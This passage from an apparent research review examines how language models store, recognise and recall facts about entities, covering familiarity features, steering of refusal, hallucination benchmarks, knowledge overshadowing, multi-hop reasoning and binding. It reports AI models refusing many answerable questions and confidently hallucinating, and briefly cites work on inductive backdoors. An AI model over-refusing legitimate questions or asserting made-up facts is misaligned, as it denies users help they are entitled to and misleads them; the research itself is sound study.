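The scoring probably lowers the ceiling of about 60%, because an answer counts as correct only if it contains the expected word. For "Paris is located in", the expected word is "Europe", so a model that continues with "France" is right but gets no credit. Accuracy on this prompt was 4.3%, even though 3.8 million passages mention both Paris and Europe. The largest open models in Li's survey also answer up to 97% of tier 3 questions, which is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling that low. However, Li chose those questions because a 32-billion-parameter model could answer them.

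The diminishing returns themselves do not conflict with the other surveys. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, average accuracy still rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so going from 1 to 10 billion parameters gives about the same gain as going from 10 to 100 billion, which adds ten times as many parameters. Li and Kandpal and colleagues found the same kind of relationship.

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, concludes that going beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters brings little benefit for knowledge-intensive uses of the OPT and Pythia models. Between 70 million and 30 billion parameters, the models' accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions stayed at 19–20%, while their prediction error fell by 31%.

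Mathematics questions, however, do not test recall of entities. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a lower score suggests that the models could not do the task at all, regardless of what they had stored. The probing studies found that larger Pythia models do encode more about places, dates and names. Marín's result therefore concerns a different ability, in models that are now old.

### What recall can reveal about representation

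A model may fail to give a fact because it never stored the fact. When asked about political science, Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. This looks more like a model with almost nothing to retrieve than a confused memory of eight books.

In other cases the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, adds no parameters, yet it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on tier 6 from 16.5% to 46.4%. That gain was unusually large; across 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points over all tiers.

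A model may also score lower because it declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's test, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tier 5, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%, so much of the apparent loss of knowledge may be due to more frequent refusals.

Correct answers are ambiguous too, because an associative memory can return the right one despite considerable interference.

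Smith and colleagues interpret their results in terms of interference. In their account, a fact's signal grows with its frequency in training, while the noise from other facts shrinks as the model gains dimensions. The model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the noise. They say their data are consistent with this account but do not claim to have derived the formula from it. They did not measure the overlap between any representations.

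A model without interference could produce much the same pattern. If it has a fixed storage capacity and stores the most frequent facts first, as the experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest, a larger capacity would let it store rarer facts too, even if no stored facts overlapped. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise treats interference as one of several ways models lose rare facts, alongside weak training signals and the splitting of names into tokens.

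If interference causes a model's errors, its wrong answers should often be correct for other entities whose vectors overlap with that of the entity in the question, and reducing the overlap should restore the right answer. Reducing the overlap would not help if the model had never stored the fact.

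## Recognising a name and knowing the facts: refusal and hallucination

When a model has not stored a fact, it can decline to answer or it can hallucinate, which means giving a false answer as if it were true. Its response depends partly on a familiarity signal, a pattern in the activations that distinguishes names that appeared often in training from rare or invented ones. This signal can be strong even in small models, while correct answers become far more common as models grow. A model can therefore recognise a name without having stored the relevant facts, and it often answers in such cases instead of declining.

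### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

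They then used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the last token of each name into features. Each feature $j$ received a separation score

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find a feature that works for any kind of entity, the team took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature for which this was highest. They found the best unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In the 2B model, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

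The unknown-entity feature responds to slightly altered famous names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Such features were also more active on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, so they detect more than odd spelling.

To test whether the features affect refusal, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat versions of the models. They added a feature's direction $d$ to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question:

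$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

In the 2B model, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% on questions about unknown entities of every type. It also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a baseball player who does not exist.

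The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so the experiment shows that these directions can control refusal, but not how much they control it at normal strength.

The features also affect recall. The attention heads that extract attributes from an entity's vector attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names. A model that wrongly treats a name as unknown may therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored.

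Steering had weaker effects on refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. This is poor evidence that larger models rely less on familiarity, because each intervention used only one feature and a larger model may spread the familiarity signal over several.

### How a familiar name switches off refusal

The autoencoders in that study were trained on base models, which have learned only to continue text. Refusal comes mostly from post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that post-training reuses a familiarity signal the base model already has.

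Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this might work in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and worked out which features activate or suppress which others. When the task was only to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model produced "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

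According to their analysis, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it. A name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group so that the model answers. When the team activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

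This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, none of these features were active and the model declined to name a paper. If this account is right, hallucination is most likely for moderately famous entities, whose names are familiar enough to prevent a refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact.

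The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because they studied only one model, they could not test whether larger models misfire less.

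### Familiarity and accuracy in four Polish models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both familiarity and accuracy in four models from the Bielik family, which is built for Polish. The models had 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the study used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that look plausible in Polish. Every prompt asked for a one-sentence answer to who or what the entity was.

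Brzezinka recorded activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. One measure of familiarity was how far a layer's activity was concentrated in a few neurons. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Concentration is 0.001 when activity is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons and 0.1 when it is spread evenly over ten. The study also used the entropy of the $p_i$, which is low when activity is concentrated, and trained a linear probe for comparison.

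The separation score is the probability that a measure ranks a random famous name and a random invented name in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the four groups of names, the better of the two concentration measures scored 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size. Choosing the best layer and measure inflates these scores. But when Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the selection, 95% of the scores for athletes were below about 0.72.

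For the 42 famous athletes, the study also collected five answers from each model and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them:

| Bielik model | Separation, concentration | Separation, probe | Strict judge: all 5 answers right | Softer judge: all 5 right | Softer judge: at least 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7B (pruned) | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
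| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The separation scores hardly change with model size, but the number of athletes with a fully correct answer rises from 0 to 19. The small models often identified the athlete but then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

Telling Lewandowski from an invented athlete is so easy that every model scores near the maximum. Because of this ceiling effect, the flat separation scores do not show whether familiarity keeps improving above 1.5 billion parameters. They are also weak evidence that the model distinguishes entities from one another. A single direction for "familiar name" could separate all famous names from all invented ones, even if the model gave two famous athletes the same vector.

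The strict judge's scores understate how much the small models know. Its prompt was a one-line question about whether the answer was factually correct. The prompt made no allowance for answers cut off at the 64-token limit, and the software counted any judge reply it could not read as "incorrect". The softer judge tolerated omissions and cut-off sentences, but required the right identity and sport and rejected answers with major invented achievements.

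Requiring five correct answers is also demanding. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each question about an athlete correctly, it will get all five right only 33% of the time, but at least three right 94% of the time. By the most lenient count, the 1.5B model already passes on 19 athletes. All the counts still rise substantially from the smallest model to the largest, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of judge or threshold.

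The 7B model is a weaker data point than the others. Its developers pruned a larger Bielik model (removed parts of it) and then trained what remained to imitate a larger model, so it may have knowledge that a 7B model trained from scratch would lack. Its result falls between those of the next smaller and next larger models when all five answers must be right, but slightly below that of the 4.5B model when three are enough.

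Odd spelling could explain part of the separation between famous and invented names, but famous names also separated from obscure real ones at 0.96 or higher. Obscure and invented athletes, both unfamiliar to the models, separated at 0.70 to 0.82, which limits how much spelling could contribute.

The familiarity probe did not reliably predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong. Where there were enough examples to judge, its scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern. A different method, which measures how much the five answers vary in meaning, predicted errors with scores of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But that test was easier because it included the obscure and invented athletes, about whom nearly every answer is wrong.

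Despite the strong signal, the models almost never refused or hedged. An audit found two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Both refusals came from the 11B model, but two are too few to establish a trend.

The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusal but did not prevent it. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B did not refuse all five times for any athlete. The separation of famous from invented names averaged 0.83 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.91 in the larger. The near-perfect scores of the smallest Bielik model may therefore be due in large part to its Polish training.

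### Does the signal track popularity?

A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), avoided the ceiling by using names with a wide range of popularity. It included the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. For each of 12 models, Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish the most popular names from invented ones, then checked whether the probe's score also rose with popularity among the real names.

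In the Bielik family, the correlation was 0.35 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.57 at 11 billion. In Qwen3, it was only 0.08 at 1.7 billion and 0.11 at 14 billion, and both Gemma-4 models scored 0.09. Training on Polish text therefore seems to matter more than size. The best evidence comes from the PLLuM models, which developers made by training existing models further on Polish text. The extra training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a 12B model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in an 8B model, without changing their size or architecture.

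The rise within Bielik also depends on the measure. The concentration measures' correlation with popularity barely changed, from 0.37 in the 1.5B model to 0.38 in the 11B model. The probe improved, but the larger model's greater width (4,096 instead of 1,536) may explain part of that improvement.

Accuracy similarly depended on how popular the name was. Bielik 11B answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular tenth of names and 68% for the most popular tenth. Qwen3-14B reached only 16% even for the most popular names, but it never declined to answer.

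Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B using the average difference between its activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing the activations for famous athletes toward "unfamiliar" raised their refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Pushing those for obscure and invented athletes toward "familiar" lowered their refusal rate from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Random directions of the same strength produced no refusals and often reduced the output to nonsense. The experiment used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it, and it altered every token the model processed or wrote. It therefore shows that a familiarity direction can control refusal, but not that refusal normally depends on it to this extent.

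Refusal in Gemma-4-12B depends on the type of entity as well as on familiarity. The model declined 52–64% of questions about real people but only 3% of those about real cities, which suggests that its training made it cautious about biographies. Bielik 11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM 12B refused none of the 1,600 questions each was asked, although probes could separate real from invented names in all three.

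### Accuracy follows size, abstention follows training

A test of how models behave when they lack a fact has to count wrong answers separately from refusals. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the two main measures are

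$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, its accuracy is 40% and its hallucination rate is 50%. The study also calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones.

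| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

The last column and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published scores. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 was much more likely to guess. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong ones.

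Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, as in the surveys of rare facts, but the hallucination rate did not fall consistently with size. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, likewise suggested that Grok 4's accuracy might be due to its 3 trillion parameters, but said Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rate.

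Larger models can still give fewer false answers overall. If the hallucination rate stays at 60% while accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, wrong answers fall from 48% to 30% of all questions. They fall because the model answers more questions correctly, even though it is no more likely to decline the ones it can't.

The contrast persists in newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but the next lowest, at 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, the 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A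 low rate doesn't require good judgement about what the model knows, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Gemini 3 Pro, from Google's previous generation, was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 and had a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. These figures imply a hallucination rate of more than 80%. The questions have changed since then and Google does not publish the models' sizes, but a fall from over 80% to 4% looks more like a result of changed training than of scale.

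Comparisons between models of similar size show the same pattern. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.8% of the entities. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined about 31% and Gemma less than 3%. Models can also decline too often. Claude Sonnet 4, which had refused many of the questions in Li's survey of factual recall, declined 49% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*.

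The most direct evidence comes from changing how a given model is trained. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers, to teach models when to abstain. On a standard set of factual questions, this cut the hallucination rate by 38.6% for Llama 3.1 and 20.3% for Qwen2.5, and slightly raised accuracy. Rewarding only correct answers had the opposite effect and eliminated abstention.

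These results show that training can change abstention without a change in size, but they don't rule out an effect of size. Testing for a size effect would require several sizes of the same model with identical post-training. The Bielik models come close to meeting this condition, but they refuse too rarely for any effect to show. In the Gemma-4 family, the 12B model refuses and the smaller one does not, which could be due to size or to differences in post-training.

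A model's abstention rate can depend on the options it is given as well as on what it knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that models could otherwise often answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it for 42% of one set of logic puzzles, although it had solved 78% of them without the option. On a set of science questions, where its accuracy had been 98%, it chose "Unknown" only 0.2% of the time. These were reasoning and exam questions, not questions about named entities.

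## Confusing, tracking and reasoning about entities as models grow

A model that does not refuse a question about an unfamiliar subject may answer with something more familiar. For example, it may complete "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) reports that such errors become more common as models grow. However, larger models are better at some tasks that require distinguishing entities, such as tracking who has what in a story.

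### When a common association displaces a rarer one

Zhang and colleagues study pairs of training statements that share most of their wording but have different answers, one of which is much more common. Overshadowing occurs when the model gives the common answer to the rarer prompt. In the North Korea example, the model answers as if the word "singer" were missing.

Let $A$ be the common answer, $a$ the words that distinguish the common prompt, and $b$ the words that distinguish the rare one. The relative hallucination rate is

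$$R = \frac{p(A \mid \text{shared words}, b)}{p(A \mid \text{shared words}, a)}$$

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts and to 45% of the rare ones, $R$ is 0.5. The team found that $R$ rises with the logarithm of three quantities, each varied while the other two stay fixed:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

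$P$ is the ratio of common to rare statements in the training data, $L$ is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing words, and $S$ is the number of parameters. The other symbols are fitted constants. In the North Korea prompt, "singer" is one token and the shared words are six tokens, so $L$ is 7. Each doubling of $P$, $L$ or $S$ adds a fixed amount to the error rate, but this pattern can only hold until the rate approaches 100%.

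The models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and the team trained them on random token sequences to control how often each statement appeared. When models were fine-tuned on invented facts, the fitted curves predicted their error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

The evidence for an effect of size is weaker than the evidence for an effect of popularity. The team's earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives these relative hallucination rates on similar random sequences:

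| Model | 10 common statements per rare one | 100 per rare one | Average of four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Pythia 410M | 57% | 92% | 79% |
| Pythia 1B | 39% | 100% | 78% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66% | 88% | 78% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63% | 93% | 82% |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 73% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-J 6B | 77% | 98% | 89% |
| Llama-2 7B | 79% | 100% | 90% |

Within the Pythia family, the average hardly changes between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model are the same size, but their averages differ by more than those of any two Pythia models. Much of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from differences between model families.

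Zhang and colleagues propose that overshadowing increases with model size because larger models compress information more efficiently. In their account, the model generalises the common pattern so strongly that the few words distinguishing the rare case lose their influence. They support this with a mathematical bound on how well a model generalises, but the bound holds everything except popularity and length constant, so it does not explain the effect of size.

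Larger models can make more overshadowing errors and still recall more facts, because the two are measured differently. Recall surveys cover many entities, whether or not a better-known entity could be confused with them. Overshadowing tests use only prompts for which a more common answer is available and wrong, and they count only the errors in which the model gives that answer. Suppose a small model answers 10% of rare prompts correctly, gives the common answer to 40% and gives some other wrong answer to 50%. If a larger model answers 30% correctly, gives the common answer to 60% and gives some other wrong answer to 10%, it makes fewer errors in total (70% rather than 90%) but more overshadowing errors.

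In some cases the model has stored the rarer association and fails to produce it. The team tested a correction that compares the model's predictions for the full prompt $X$ with its predictions for a version $X'$ in which the overshadowed words are masked. In its basic form, it scores each possible next token $y$ by

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

so that a token loses its lead if it would be just as likely without the word "singer". On the team's own synthetic test, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2 7B from 21% to 47% without any further training. A model that had never stored the rare associations could not have gained so much.

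This correction changes the output probabilities, not the internal vectors, so it does not show that overlapping representations cause the errors. The 2025 paper leaves the model's internal representations to future work. In the earlier paper, stronger weight decay made overshadowing more common, and in the toy network of Prieto and colleagues it strengthened the clusters of related words, which fits an explanation based on overlap. But neither study measured both overlap and overshadowing.

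### Reasoning through an unstated entity

A question can also depend on an entity it never names. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name, Lula. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning and call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity. The reasoning is latent if the model answers without first writing the singer's name.

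Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in Llama-2 models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they took the vector $x^l$ at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" in layer $l$ and projected it onto the output vocabulary. Their recall score is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

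$$\text{EntRec}(x^l) = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\, W_U\big)_{\text{first token of the name}}$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. They then checked whether the score for Stevie Wonder was higher than with a different song, such as "Thriller", or a different relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

For the second hop, they nudged the same vector in the direction that raises the recall score most steeply:

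$$\hat{x}^l = x^l + \alpha \nabla_{x^l} \text{EntRec}(x^l)$$

If the model uses the bridge entity, this should make its answer more like its answer to the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance, and how many of the 52 types of prompt had a success rate above 0.8:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
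| First hop, compared with a different song or other subject | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, compared with a different relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Types above 0.8, first hop (different subject) | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| Types above 0.8, second hop | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The larger models were better at working out whom a description refers to (the first hop), but no better at using the result (the second hop). The evidence for the second hop comes from an intervention on the activations, while the evidence for the first only shows that the prompt changes the vector. The intervention is also limited, because it shows whether a tiny change to the vector helps but not by how much, and because it pushes the vector toward the token "Stevie", a name other people share.

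One possible reason for the weak second hop is that the bridge entity appears too late. When a prompt names Stevie Wonder, early layers add his attributes to the vector at his name. In Llama-2 7B, however, the recall score for an unnamed bridge entity responded most reliably at layer 31, near the end of the network. Projections onto the vocabulary are least reliable in early layers, so they may miss an earlier signal. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly summarises other studies of model internals as showing that a model's higher layers often do not use the bridge entity, even when the model retrieves the right one.

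Training data also matter. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people with biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, and gave each person a friend and an enemy. They asked two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters answered 93–94% of one-hop questions correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions, even after fine-tuning on examples of both.

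The results changed when the original training data included two-hop statements about some of the people. When these statements left out the friend's name, as the test questions do, the smallest model correctly answered 54% of new two-hop questions about those people. The best mix of formats raised this to 76%. Statements that always named the friend did not help when used alone. For people who never appeared in a two-hop statement, accuracy stayed at 1–2% in every version. The models had apparently learned something about those particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

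By changing the training data, Karmim and colleagues showed what causes success on these questions, but they did not measure how the models represented the people. They argue that more parameters cannot replace a missing training signal. However, their largest model is tiny by current standards, and they leave open whether ordinary text, in which related facts often occur together, could provide that signal.

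*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) examines models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they had learned from ordinary text.

Recent commercial models do much better on facts from ordinary text. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions that are hard to answer by memory or guesswork, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The models had to answer immediately:

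| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The developers do not publish these models' sizes, so the improvement may come from scale, training or both. Claude Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's score is less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off, and Greenblatt had to use a workaround to suppress it.

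Part of the difficulty is in computation rather than in what the model has stored. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the model more token positions to compute with but no new information. Without the added numbers, two-hop accuracy fell from 60% to 46% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 31% to 17% for Opus 4.

Models are much better at recalling two facts separately than at using one result to look up another. Opus 4.5 answered 86% of questions that asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. A model can represent every entity in a question well enough to recall facts about each one and still fail to connect those facts.

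Models can struggle to follow a chain of facts even when the text states every link. Part 4.2 (2026) of Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models* tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The text gives three people's birth years, then says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing is right a third of the time, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. By contrast, Opus 4.5 followed two- and three-step chains perfectly when Greenblatt supplied the facts as tables and repeated the problem.

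Models can also infer an unstated entity during training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model on scattered facts that together point to one person, and the model then showed other traits of that person. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the training caused the change in behaviour, but it does not identify the internal representation responsible. It also does not show an effect of scale, which would require giving the same training to several sizes of one model.

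### Binding entities to attributes within a text

Much of what a model must track about an entity is true only within one text. If a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model needs the stored fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand to say which city Bob lives in. But the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in this passage, so the model has to hold that temporary link, called a binding, in its activations. A model may bind Bob to Thailand correctly without having any stored knowledge of Bob, so good binding is not evidence that the model has distinct long-term representations of people.

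Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark each pair with matching vectors. If $e$ is the $k$-th entity in the passage and $a$ is its attribute, their activations are approximately

$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms encode the identity of the person or country. The binding vectors $b$ depend only on the pair's place in the order, so Alice would get the same binding vector as anyone else named first. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding vector matches his.

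Feng and Steinhardt tested this by intervening in LLaMA-30B. They estimated the difference between the binding vectors of the first and second pairs, then used it to swap the two countries' vectors. The model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's vectors as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same length had almost no effect.

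The swaps worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models, which Feng and Steinhardt interpret as a sign of more robust structure. Part of this trend may occur because larger models are better at the task, since a swap can redirect answers only if the model can already answer from the passage.

When Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs similar binding vectors in LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two options. This is direct evidence that overlap between binding vectors causes a model to confuse entities. But the researchers mapped the distances between binding vectors in only one model, so they did not show whether larger models keep them further apart.

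Longer lists require more than one mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with up to 20 pairs or larger groups. They ran the model on a second text that paired the names and foods differently, then copied the activation at its last token into the first run. In one example, the second text listed "Ann loves pie" second and asked what Ann loves. The model could then respond to the first text in three informative ways:

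- "Jam" means that the activation carried a position, because Joe's jam is second in the first text.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name Ann, because Ann loves ale in the first text.
- "Pie" means that it carried a pointer to the answer itself.

The models used all three kinds of information. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and often led to a neighbouring group. The name and the direct pointer were more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the entity in group $i$:

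$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve around the position $i_P$, and it is wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms add a fixed amount for the group that the name points to ($i_L$) and the group that the direct pointer picks out ($i_R$). This formula scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, at predicting the output probabilities of Gemma 2 2B after an intervention. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, worse than assigning every group the same probability.

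Nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters all used the same mixture of the three mechanisms. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, adding up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups made the name less influential and the position less precise. A model may therefore confuse two entities in a long text even if it represents both names clearly.

### Tracking entities through a story

In stories, models must also keep track of facts that change. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which a character moves up to four objects, such as a key or a letter, between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. In the explicit task, the model has to say where an object ended up. The implicit task compares the probabilities the model assigns to a continuation that fits the story and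 one that does not, so guessing scores 50%.

On the implicit task, accuracy in the Pythia family rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Since these models share their training data, this is good evidence that size improves accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model already matched the human participants, who averaged 79.3% on a similar forced choice, but they had at most 40 seconds to read each story, so their score reflects quick reading. Earlier tests, in which models had to follow objects between numbered boxes, had found reliable tracking only in much larger models trained on a lot of computer code.

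The OLMo 2 models also tended to improve with size, but the 32-billion-parameter base model did worse on the implicit task than the 13-billion one. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that changes in its training were the cause. On the explicit task, the versions trained to follow instructions rose from 55.3% at 1 billion parameters to 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion.

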